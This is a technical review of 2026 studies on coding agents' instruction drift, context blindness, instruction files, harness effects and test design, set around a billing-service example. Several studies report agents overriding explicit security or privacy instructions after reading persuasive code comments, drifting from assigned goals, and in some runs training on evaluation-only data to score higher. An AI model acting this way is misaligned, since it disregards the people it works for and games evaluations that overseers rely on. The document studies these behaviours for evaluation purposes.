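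Drift fell significantly when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. An instruction just to maximise profit may leave it unclear whether the agent can still consider a client's objections, so some of the drift under the shorter instructions may reflect that ambiguity.

In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift after the switch in any of 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. The instructions explicitly told them to sell, so keeping the stocks broke a commission rule, which doesn't fit Gamage's suggestion that omission rules fade while commission rules persist.

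Context length alone explained little of the drift. When one repeated token filled the same space as the profit phase, drift was much lower in nearly every case. In a test close to a fresh-session control, the researchers kept the agent's portfolio but deleted its conversation. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the profit phase, so the conversation history was a more likely cause than the growing complexity of the portfolio.

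The drift score changes slowly because it counts every investment since the evaluation began. An agent that kept to its goal for 15 quarters and then abandoned it would finish with a moderate score, even though all its recent purchases were wrong. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the test with newer models and scored only what the agent held at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a score of zero.

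Under strongly worded instructions, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued its behaviour, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the instructed goal.

### Comments that argue against an instruction

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pressure makes coding agents break instructions. The agents ran in OpenCode, a harness that puts a project's `AGENTS.md` file into the model's opening instructions. The file contained an instruction that favoured one value over another, with examples for each module. The agent then received 12 coding requests, in an order that varied from run to run. A program checked the code from each request against the instruction.

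The researchers tested each instruction and its opposite, with and without code comments that argued against it. None of the comments came from the user. Some gave technical reasons, while others claimed to come from a colleague, a reviewer or an outside authority, and some were much more urgent than others.

| Values | Instruction | Opposite instruction | Main result with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
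| Utility and privacy | Send complete user records to the analytics system | Anonymise every record | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction, while Grok Code Fast 1 broke its opposite |
| Convenience and security | Write test passwords into the code | Keep passwords out of the code | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke the instruction more often as the session went on |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before sensitive operations | GPT-5 mini broke the instruction in every run by the ninth request |

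With three models and ten runs of each combination, the experiment had 360 runs and 4,320 requests. GPT-5 mini changed most clearly on the login instruction. According to a language model that judged the edits, GPT-5 mini deliberately broke this instruction in none of the ten runs at first and in all ten by the ninth request. With so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 31% at the start and as low as 69% by the ninth request, at 95% confidence. The rise is still unlikely to be due to chance. The later requests are also unlikely to have been simply harder, because the order of requests varied.

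But the agent also met more comments as it worked, so later requests came with more pressure as well as a longer session. The runs without comments help separate the two. Over the same 12 requests, GPT-5 mini broke the instruction to send complete user records almost every time with the comments and never without them.

These violations don't look like forgetting, even where they count as instruction drift. In one case, Grok Code Fast 1 acknowledged the rule about anonymising records, then overrode it, citing the comments. An agent may treat a reviewer's comment as newer information from the organisation. Restating the rule might not stop such an agent, but telling it whose instructions take priority might.

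The password instruction produced a different pattern. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it increasingly often even when no comments argued against it, and the judge didn't find these violations deliberate. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been unable to follow the instruction. Forgetting would be recorded the same way, because the checking program counted a violation whenever none of the listed passwords appeared in the code. If an agent included the password when given the same step in a fresh session, inability would be an unlikely explanation.

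In the login tests, one Grok Code Fast 1 run broke the instruction at every step and its other runs never broke it, so that model's violations there aren't drift.

GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy much more readily than instructions that favored them. The researchers take this as a sign of which values the models hold more strongly. Agents that lost the instruction and returned to safe habits would produce a similar imbalance, because those habits would break one instruction and satisfy its opposite. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5 mini's results on user records, because the habit would also have appeared without the comments.

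The codebases were small, and every pair of values involved security or privacy. The results may not apply to a neutral rule such as adding a changelog line. In the billing service, a tester could study pressure on the rule against changing `legacy/` by adding comments that say customers on old contracts need the same update. The test would combine long and fresh sessions with and without the comments. Suppose agents break the rule at step 8 in these shares of runs:

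| | No comments | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 5% | 25% |
| Long session | 10% | 70% |

The comments add 20 percentage points in a fresh session, and a long session adds 5 without them. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 30%. The other 40 points come from combining them, perhaps because the agent has read one argument after another. Without the fresh sessions, the tester couldn't tell whether the comments near step 8 were persuasive enough by themselves.

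### More rules at the start

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the server for a small publishing site from an empty folder. Every task required the same behaviour, such as letting users post articles and comments, and named one of eight web frameworks. They then added up to three rules about how to build the server: arrange the code in four layers, use a particular database, and use a particular library to access the database.

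This produced 80 tasks at four levels. The main score is the average share of 291 checks that the program passes. The table gives scores for three of the ten model-harness combinations.

| Extra rules | Tasks | MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 95.6% | 73.0% | 78.2% |
| One | 24 | 97.0% | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| Two | 32 | 87.3% | 42.7% | 27.1% |
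| Three | 16 | 78.6% | 27.6% | 48.0% |

To save money, the researchers gave MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-5.2 only 16 of the 80 tasks. The eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks without extra rules lost an average of 30 percentage points when all three rules applied. Adding a rule didn't always lower the score, since GPT-5.2 did better with three rules than with two.

The experiment varied the number of rules. The agent received them all in its first prompt, and the researchers scored only the result, so they didn't measure whether agents followed the rules less as they worked. Runs with more rules were also longer. The average run processed about 1.0 million input tokens without extra rules and 3.1 million with three extra rules, counting text again each time the harness resent it. The experiment can't separate any effect of the extra length from the effect of the rules.

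The loss doesn't necessarily come from disobedience either. A run scored zero if a program found that the agent had broken one of the extra rules, but without this penalty, the average loss would still have been 28 points. The researchers attributed only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failed runs and none of MiniMax-M2.5's to rule violations. In about 71% of failed runs from both models, the server started but behaved incorrectly. However, the program only searched the code for patterns, so it could have missed some violations, such as an agent loading the required library without using it.

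The kind of rule also mattered more than the number of rules. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed by only one rule. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered the score by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3, and the four-layer design by 9.1. Requiring a particular library on top of a database lowered it by less than 2. Wrong database queries and database errors were common causes of failure. The simplest explanation is that some rules made the program harder to write, which is closer to inability than to drift.

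In 20 further tasks, agents had to restore missing features in existing projects that used layers, a database and an access library. Only GPT-5.2 completed more than half, and only in one of its two harnesses. The agents had to learn each project's conventions from the code, so context blindness could have caused some of the failures. The researchers note that they can't isolate the effect of the conventions in these tasks.

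To find out whether more rules cause drift, a tester would need rules that don't make the code harder to write. The billing service could have 3 such rules in one set of runs, and those 3 plus 9 others in another. The tester would score the 3 shared rules at every step. If compliance with them is lower from the first step in the runs with 12 rules, the agent has trouble handling so many at once. If compliance starts equally high but falls faster, the extra rules make drift worse.

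As the set of rules grows, agents follow the whole set less often even if they follow each rule equally well, so the tester shouldn't use that measure for comparison. A longer instruction file can't substitute for more rules, because it doesn't necessarily give the agent more to do at each step. McMillan found no detectable effect of file length between 25 and 500 lines.

### Requirements that arrive late

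Users often work out what they want as they go. Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When the Specification Emerges*, tested whether this makes the finished program less faithful to the design, an effect they call SLUMP. They had a language model turn 20 recent machine-learning papers into checklists totalling 371 components and write about 60 requests per paper that revealed the design gradually. Claude Code and Codex worked through these requests and, in separate runs, received the whole paper at the start.

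The researchers gave each component a score from 0, if no code attempted it, to 4, if the code closely matched the design. They also measured how much of the code in separate modules the final program reused. The overall score is

S = ½ (M / 4) + ½ U

where M is the average component score and U is the share of the modules' public functions, classes and other named parts that the final program uses.

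| Harness | Requirements | M | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gradual | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Claude Code | All at the start | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Codex | Gradual | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |
| Codex | All at the start | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |

Having the whole paper at the start raised the overall score by 0.116 in Claude Code, where it helped on 16 of the 20 papers, and by 0.071 in Codex, where it helped on 14. Without it, both agents had lower reuse, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap in Claude Code and almost all of it in Codex. Codex implemented the components equally well either way.

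An agent can have low reuse without breaking an instruction. If it builds one module per request without knowing the whole design, it may write pieces that the final program doesn't need. The lower component scores in Claude Code are better evidence that the agent lost part of what the user asked for.

That interpretation holds only if the agent had enough information. The researchers checked whether a competent agent could have inferred each component from the requests and the repository. They judged that 358 of the 371 components were part of the agreed design and could be inferred this way. But on average, the requests fully specified only two thirds of a paper's components. The agent had to combine hints from several requests to work out the rest, so it could also have missed a component because of context blindness or inability.

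A language model scored the components, using at most eight tool calls for each. On a sample of 120, its scores exactly matched one person's in 92% of cases and another's in 87%, about as often as the two people matched each other (88%). Its most common clear mistake was scoring 0 when the code did exist.

One case shows how drift could contribute to the loss. By turn 40, the requests had specified how a model of large molecules should update three kinds of data. The agent wrote a module that did this correctly, but when it assembled the final program, it bypassed that module, left out one update and changed another. The final score doesn't record that the agent followed the requirement and then stopped.

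Yan and colleagues state that they don't measure drift within a session. That would require scoring each component when the agent first finishes it and again at the end. Suppose the agent gets 300 of the 371 components right at first, and 250 of those are still right at the end. It has lost 50 of the 300, or 17%, while the other 71 were wrong from the start.

### Keeping a record of the design

The researchers also tested ProjectGuard, a program that keeps one record of design decisions and another of the repository's files, functions and classes. Before each request, it gives the agent a summary of the relevant parts. It can also start a fresh session when the current one's context window is nearly full.

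In Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the average component score from 2.718 to 3.000, which closed 90% of the gap to 3.031. Fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181, and absent or wrong ones fell from 72 to 49. The improvement varied greatly between papers, with a median recovery of only 35%. Codex had almost no component gap to close, but reuse improved on 15 of the 19 papers with usable results.

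The recovery suggests that many of the losses in Claude Code were avoidable even when the requirements arrived gradually. The cause is unclear because ProjectGuard reminds the agent of decisions, describes the existing code and sometimes replaces a long session with a new one, and any of these could explain the recovery. Comparing ProjectGuard with a plain list of earlier decisions would show how much of the gain came from reminding the agent.

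### When gradual requests help

On another benchmark, FeatureLoop, all 12 models tested did better when requirements arrived in stages than when they got the full list at the start. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 61 tasks in existing repositories. They completed 40.3% of tasks with the full list, 51.6% with staged requirements, and 64.1% with staged requirements and reports of failures.

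Late requirements don't have one consistent effect. The FeatureLoop and SLUMP results may differ because the tasks do. FeatureLoop has two to eight stages with clear requests and tests whether the program works, while SLUMP has about 60 requests, many of them incomplete, and compares the code with a design. Each new request in FeatureLoop also gives the agent another chance to work on the program. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which is closer to SLUMP, reports that strong results with a single complete prompt don't carry over when a simulated user reveals the requirements one at a time, although it ran its single-prompt tests only once.

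FeatureLoop measures change over time by repeating the checks for earlier requirements after each stage. Of the requirements that had passed and were checked again, 11.4% later failed. This comes closer to drift than a low final score does, but an agent can break a working feature by accident while editing something else. To count such failures as instruction drift, a tester would have to show that the agent stopped following the requirement, for example by deliberately replacing the feature with something the user had ruled out.

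| Study | What it varies | When it scores the agent | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Opposing messages, and time spent on another goal | At every step, counting all earlier investments | Drift under pressure, but in investing and not coding |
| *Inherited Goal Drift* | Whether the agent takes over from one that has drifted | At every step | Whether an agent copies a bad example |
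| Saebo and colleagues | The direction of the instruction, and comments against it | After each of 12 requests | Change over time and the effect of comments, but not whether a fresh session would go equally wrong |
| Dente and colleagues | The number and kind of rules | Once, at the end | Whether programs work less well under more rules |
| Yan and colleagues | Whether the design arrives at once or gradually | Once, at the end | The total cost of gradual requirements, but not when or why the losses occurred |
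| Feng and colleagues, FeatureLoop | Whether requirements arrive in stages, and whether the user reports failures | After each stage | Whether working features later break, but not whether the agent stopped following an instruction |

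## How do the harness and its instruction files change the result?

Whether a fact is in the default context can depend on the harness. Suppose the tester writes the billing service's handling fee of 137 cents into a file called `AGENTS.md`. Codex loads that file at the start, so its agent already has the fee and the task becomes a supplied-fact control. Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` instead, so its agent may have to find the fee. If the tester compared the two, Codex would seem much better at finding facts, although its agent never had to search.

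Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* by writing the same text to `AGENTS.md` for Codex and Qwen Code and to `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. That works for standing instructions, but a planted fact belongs in an ordinary file that no harness loads automatically, such as `config/billing.yaml`.

### Recording the default context

An update can change which files a harness loads, so the tester should record what the harness sends. *OctoBench* routed every request through a proxy, a program between the harness and the model that saves whatever passes through it. This was necessary because harnesses add instructions that the user never sees, including mid-session reminders.

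The tester should check the later requests as well as the first, because if the harness repeats the changelog rule before every step, the test no longer measures whether an agent keeps following a rule it received once.

A log of the files the agent opened can't replace a record of what the harness put in its context. Gloaguen and colleagues saw GPT-5.1 mini search for instruction files and read them, sometimes several times, even though the harness had already put them in its context. From the log alone, the agent would seem to have found those instructions by itself.

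A test report should record the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the harness and the model | An update may change the built-in instructions or the files that load |
| The complete first request, including notes saved from earlier sessions | It may already contain the required fact |
| Instructions that the harness adds later | They may repeat a standing instruction |
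| Tools, including web access and helper agents | A better search tool may find more facts, and a helper may read a fact without passing it on |
| Folders the agent can read | The answer may be in one of them |
| Compaction threshold and limits on tool output | Either may keep a fact or rule from the model |
| Limits on steps, tokens, time and money | The agent may run out before it finishes |

Some of these settings are easy to overlook. Gloaguen and colleagues set Qwen Code to compact the conversation at 60% of a 256,000-token limit and to cut the output of shell commands to 2,000 tokens. With shell output cut this short, an agent could print a long configuration file and never see the fee, even though the log shows that it opened the file. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 could hand parts of the work, such as exploring the repository, to the smaller Haiku 4.5, so a missed fact could be Haiku's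 mistake.

### Do instruction files help agents solve tasks?

Gloaguen and colleagues built CTXBench, a set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. They ran each task with no instruction file, with one the agent had generated using its harness's recommended command, and with the developers' own. Four combinations of model and harness attempted each task once per condition.

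| Model and harness | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Each success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and neither kind of file had a statistically significant effect on success. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from popular repositories, generated files lowered the average success rate by only about half a point. But on CTXBench, both kinds of file raised the average cost per task by roughly a fifth, a statistically significant increase.

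The paper's conclusions changed between versions. In the first, from February 2026, the researchers called the benchmark AgentBench and wrote that instruction files tend to reduce success. In the later version, they described the loss from generated files and the gain from developer-written files as marginal. Summaries based on the first version may therefore overstate the harm.

The agents followed the instruction files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository when they had an instruction file. Removing the advice about testing from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost on CTXBench from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in its success rate.

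One reason may be that the files repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the rest of the documentation, generated files improved success by an average of 2.7% in the three combinations they tested. The requests may also have left the files little to add, because a model had rewritten each request as a detailed description, including the exact wording of any messages the program had to print. The same rewriting raised GPT-5.2's success on SWE-bench from 57.0% to 70.8% without any instruction file.

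The tests checked whether the code worked, so an instruction file could have improved the code's style without raising the score. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much instruction files help enforce a team's conventions.

Many of the instruction files included an overview of the repository, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one. A supplied-fact control therefore has to state the particular fact the agent needs for the edit, rather than give a general overview.

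### When the written standard is wrong

An instruction file can also be out of date. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a file of ten engineering rules and working code that broke either four or all ten of them. The agents followed the file over the code in all 39 trials. In some trials, the file contained the better rule, such as storing money in whole cents, and the code used the worse one. In others, the researchers swapped the two, so good programming habits could not explain why the agents followed the file.

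The result held for three models in one harness and also held in a second harness. At 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 91%. The experiment doesn't show why agents followed the written standard over the example. They may treat a written rule as more authoritative, or the order in which they read the two may matter.

A second experiment measured how much a wrong standard worsens the agent's coding choices. Each condition had ten trials of 12 tasks, and a program counted how often the agent chose the better of two ways to write the code.

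| What the agent had | Decisions scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A correct standard and code that agreed with it | 1,125 | 100% |
| Good code and no standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| An outdated standard and good code | 1,195 | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. That follows for their file, in which every contested rule was wrong, but most real files are probably only partly outdated. If agents follow every rule in a file and a share *s* of the rules is wrong, they choose the better form in 1 − *s* of their decisions, compared with 33% without the file. Assuming that all the rules matter equally, keeping the file is better than deleting it as long as fewer than about two thirds of its rules are wrong, though correcting it is better than either.

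An outdated instruction file can make an agent appear to have missed context that it actually read. Suppose `AGENTS.md` gives the old handling fee of 100 cents, while `config/billing.yaml` gives the current fee of 137. An agent in Codex might read both files and write 100, while an agent in Claude Code that read only the configuration file would write 137. The tester could wrongly conclude that the first agent hadn't found the configuration file. Before testing for context blindness, the tester should search the instruction files for anything that contradicts the fact the agent is supposed to find.

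### Rules from several sources

An agent may follow a written standard over the code but follow other instructions over that standard. *OctoBench* included 32 extra tasks, each with one pair of conflicting instructions. Depending on the model, agents followed the harness's opening instructions over the project's documentation in 61% to 94% of cases, and the user's request over the documentation in 67% to 96%. When the user's request conflicted with the harness's instructions, some models favoured the user and others the harness.

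Where the tester puts a standing instruction can change the result. An agent might keep following a rule against changing `legacy/` despite a conflicting request if the rule came from the harness, but not if it came from `AGENTS.md`. A long session and its fresh-session control need the rule in the same place, or the comparison will measure the effect of moving it.

The main part of *OctoBench* avoids conflicting instructions. It has 217 tasks in 34 environments, built for the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. The researchers wrote 72 tasks by hand and generated the rest with a model. The tasks have 7,098 yes-or-no checks, about 33 each, covering rules in the user's request, instruction files, tool descriptions, saved notes and other sources. Three language models judged the recorded trajectories against these checks.

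Across eight models, agents passed an average of 80% to 86% of the checks that applied to a task, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. Both scores measure rule-following, not whether the finished program works, although the researchers present the difference as a gap between solving a task and following its rules. *ANCHOR* gives better evidence of that gap because it also scored task completion.

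Much of the difference between the two scores comes from the number of checks. If an agent passed each of 33 checks 85.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass all of them in 0.6% of tasks (0.856^33). Claude Opus 4.5 had that average but passed every check in 28.1% of tasks, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

The all-or-nothing score is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, because one wrong judgement among 33 can turn a perfect run into a failure. In a sample of about 200 checks, a language model agreed with a human expert 81.5% of the time on average, while two experts agreed with each other 91% of the time.

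The share of tasks in which an agent passed every check varied greatly between harnesses:

| Model | Claude Code | Kilo | Droid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 20.0% | 40.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18.6% | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8% | 15.2% | 12.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranked third of the eight models in Claude Code and seventh in Kilo, so a ranking from one harness may not hold in another. But the harness may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks seem to have differed too. Sonnet's overall score was 14.7%. It would have been 9.6% if each harness had run the same number of tasks, so most of the tasks must have used Claude Code. To isolate the effect of the harness, a tester would have to run the same tasks in each one.

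Most models, though not Opus 4.5, also passed all checks less often in longer runs. Longer runs may have involved harder tasks or more rules, so this result doesn't measure drift.

### Equal results with unequal spending

Agents that perform equally well can use very different numbers of input tokens. Mohammadi and colleagues compared six combinations of model and harness on tasks of three sizes. All 144 trials passed every test, but input tokens per run ranged from 293,882 to 3,752,134, a factor of 12.8. Peak context size differed by a factor of only 1.8.

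The gap arises because a harness resends the conversation after each tool call. The combination that used the fewest tokens made five tool calls, and the one that used the most made 79. If each call led to one further request, they made 6 and 80 requests of similar size, averaging about 49,000 and 47,000 tokens each.

The harness alone doesn't explain the difference, since four of the six combinations used Claude Code with different models. In a follow-up with Claude Code, Haiku used 5.7 million input tokens and Opus used 459,000, and both passed every test. Using more tokens did not make up for facts the researchers withheld.

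Token counts are also a poor guide to cost. Most of the input was text the provider had stored from an earlier request, which it bills at a much lower rate. Excluding that text, the totals ranged from 22 to 163,236 tokens, and the combinations ranked in a different order. Codex can split its work among several agents, and counting only the first agent's tokens would have understated its total by a factor of about three.

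A token limit can therefore cause failures that look like blindness or drift. With a limit of one million input tokens, the combination that needs the fewest tokens would finish, while the one that needs the most would stop after using little more than a quarter of what it needed. The tester should set the limit well above the highest token use in a pilot and report every run that reaches it.

### Can training replace reminders?

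Some harnesses remind the agent of a rule or an error during the task, which can help. *OctoBench* told four models which checks they had failed and let them try again, and the share of tasks on which they passed every check rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. But reminders take up context, and somebody has to build them into the harness.

*OPRD*, short for On-Policy Reminder Distillation, is a training method intended to make them unnecessary. It works as follows:

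1. The model attempts a coding task without reminders.
2. If the finished code passes the tests, training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did.
3. If the code fails, the researchers' system writes reminders based on the errors. A global reminder summarises the failed tests and applies to the whole attempt. A local one applies only to the decision after a particular result. For instance, if an edit fails because the text to replace occurs in several places, the reminder is to include more of the surrounding code.
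4. A second copy of the model, the teacher, reads the failed attempt with the reminders added. Training then moves the first copy, the student, towards the teacher's choices, but the student never sees the reminders.

For each token in a failed attempt, the training reduces

KL = Σ p_student(v) log [p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens *v*, and each *p* is the probability that the student or the teacher gives to that token. The value is zero when the two agree. It is large when the student strongly favours a token that the teacher, having seen the reminders, considers unlikely.

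The main experiment used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, in Claude Code. The researchers first trained it on successful coding runs and on examples of following reminders. They tested the model at every stage, without reminders, on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Training so far | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.6% |
| Successful coding runs | 39.3% |
| The same, plus examples of following reminders | 41.6% |
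| The same, plus reminder distillation | 47.9% |

A model with about twice as many parameters improved from 44.4% to 55.9%. On 200 further tasks, errors in the smaller model's trajectories fell from 446 to 222. These errors included ignoring a failed command and widening a change without evidence.

Training reduced the model's reliance on reminders, but the experiment doesn't show that it removed the need for them. Just before the last stage of training, adding reminders during the task raised the average by 4.9 points, to about 46.5%. The final model did slightly better than that without reminders. The researchers didn't report results for the final model with reminders, so reminders might still improve it. They also didn't report a version of the last stage that left reminders out of the training, so some of the gain may have come from more training alone.

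The results also don't show whether the method reduces instruction drift. The reminders mostly concerned tool errors, the scope of a change and testing, and the researchers didn't score a user's standing instruction step by step. A tester could do that with the billing refactor by measuring compliance with the changelog rule at step 8, before and after training. Suppose the results are as follows:

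| | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% |
| After training | 85% | 91% |

Reminders add 30 points before training and 6 afterward, so training has removed most of the need for them. The tester should also run the trained model without the changelog rule. If the model still adds a changelog line for every module, it has learned to write changelogs rather than to keep following instructions.

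## How do you tell blindness, drift and plain inability apart in the results?

A tester can learn more about why a step failed by repeating it with the missing fact supplied, then in a fresh session without that fact, and then in a fresh session with it. The finished code and the list of files the agent opened are not enough to explain the failure. Each version needs several runs.

### Why file reads are weak evidence

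Mohammadi and colleagues proved that estimates based on file reads overstate the number of facts an agent is missing, because the agent may know a fact without reading it. Suppose an edit needs five facts, and the agent has read two, remembers two from training and lacks one. The estimate counts three facts as missing instead of one. The tester can't correct for this, because the log doesn't record how many facts the agent remembered.

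An agent may also open the right file but miss the fact it needs. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 trajectories with the files and functions that each reference solution changed. On PolyBench Verified, a benchmark in four programming languages, 41% of GPT-5's failed runs in SWE-agent opened at least half of the changed files but saw fewer than half of the changed functions. A list of opened files would overstate how well these searches went.

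Mohammadi and colleagues gave each run a reading score, the share of import-linked files that the agent had recently read before an edit. Across 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the score predicted success no better than chance, with an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.49. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

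The import links may be another cause, besides the models' familiarity with these projects. On tasks where the researchers had built the dependencies themselves, the links led to only 40% of the files that mattered, and 60% of the links led to files that didn't. The researchers deliberately hid dependencies from imports in those tasks, so the links may be more useful in ordinary code. An earlier version of the score had an AUC above 0.92, but part of that score depended on whether the run had succeeded. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed that part.

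Other studies did find a link between context and success. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents and found that agents that gathered context before editing succeeded more often. Li and colleagues found that models with higher recall tended to solve more tasks. But both results compare different agents or models, and those that search well may also program well, so a tester can't use either result to infer why a single step failed.

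More reading isn't always a good sign either. According to *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026), each model usually has a point beyond which opening more files suggests that the agent is struggling. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, reads of the withheld files rose from 5.5 to 10 and then 13 as the researchers removed more facts. Normal behavior also differs between agents. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 trajectories and found that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in consistently different ways.

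An agent can edit the right place and still be context-blind. Kim and colleagues found that the more capable models in SWE-agent and OpenHands had reached and edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. Some of these failures could be context blindness even though they look like plain inability, because the "right functions" were only those that the reference solution changed. In the billing service, an agent that edits the refund function without ever opening `config/billing.yaml` would be counted among these failures.

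Mehtiyev and Assunção's study includes 12 tasks that need only a small change to one file but that none of the 19 agents solved. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. One task involves a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on certain screens and saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time someone saves and reloads the figure. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the 12 failures to gaps in architectural reasoning and domain knowledge. If an agent solved the matplotlib task once the prompt explained how the library stores the resolution, the cause would be a missing fact. If it still failed, inability would be more likely.

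A more informative log would record facts as well as files. Mohammadi and colleagues propose that agents state, before each edit, which facts they rely on and which version of the file each fact came from. In 300 simulated failures, the log always showed whether a fact was missing, out of date or known only to another agent, while counts of reads, edits and tests could not distinguish these causes. But an agent may be wrong about what it relied on, and the researchers have tried the method only on constructed examples.

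### Choosing a scorer

The diagnosis also depends on how the tester decides that a step has failed. The four usual methods suit different parts of the billing task, and each has a typical error.

| Scorer | Good use in the billing service | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Checking the amount of a refund | Passing code with a fault that no test covers |
| Static check, a program that inspects the code without running it | Checking for a new changelog line | Flagging something harmless |
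| Human review | Deciding whether an unusual solution is acceptable | Rejecting acceptable work |
| Model judge | Rating how clearly the agent reported a missing fee | Overlooking something that is there |

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared hidden tests with human review. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The tests rejected valid patches less often, in one of the 27 issues METR checked. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests far more often, but it covered only problems its model had not consistently solved.

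The maintainers also made mistakes, or at least disagreed with earlier decisions. When METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used static checks to catch agents that broke the rules of a machine-learning task. One check traced data to see whether an agent had trained its model on data meant only for evaluation. The researchers read every piece of flagged code and cleared seven, four of them because the check had traced the data incorrectly. A tester should also read a sample of the unflagged code, since static checks can miss violations.

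The same experiment gives a good reason to score rule-following separately from results. Only ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, but those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs on the hidden data. A tester who looked only at those scores would have ranked rule-breaking runs best.

The typical error of a model judge is to give a component zero although the code exists, as sometimes happened in Yan and colleagues' study of late requirements. In a drift test, the same mistake would count a step that followed the rule as a violation.

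If a scorer makes the same errors in every condition, the measured difference shrinks. Let *a* be the share of good work it rejects and *b* the share of bad work it accepts. Then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

A reviewer who rejects 32% of good work and accepts no bad work would reduce a true gap of 35 percentage points to a measured gap of 24. Errors that become more common during a session are worse, because they can look like drift. For example, a judge that reads the whole trajectory may overlook more changelog lines as the trajectory grows. Giving the judge only the changes from the step it is scoring avoids this.

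### Diagnosing a failed step

Suppose an agent fails at step 8 of the billing refactor. Before looking for a cause, the tester should confirm that the test accepts a correct solution and that the agent didn't run into a limit set by the harness. The diagnosis then takes four sets of runs, all starting from the saved repository as it was just before step 8:

1. Continue the original session and repeat the request unchanged. If the agent now usually passes, the failure was an occasional slip.
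2. Continue the original session, but add the missing fact to the request.
3. Start a fresh session with the standing instructions restated, but without supplying the fact.
4. Start a fresh session and supply the fact too.

In the next table, "passes" means that the agent passes in most of the repeated runs, and the unchanged step usually fails.

| Fact supplied | Fresh session | Both | Most likely explanation |
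|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Passes | Context blindness |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | A problem caused by the long session, which is instruction drift if the agent broke a rule it had kept earlier |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | Context blindness brought on by the long session |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Both blindness and drift |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Plain inability, an unclear request or another missing fact |

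In the third row, the agent can find the fact in a fresh session but not late in a long one. It may, for instance, be relying on an old version of a file that it read at step 2, or it may have stopped searching. Supplying the fact fixes the edit without another search.

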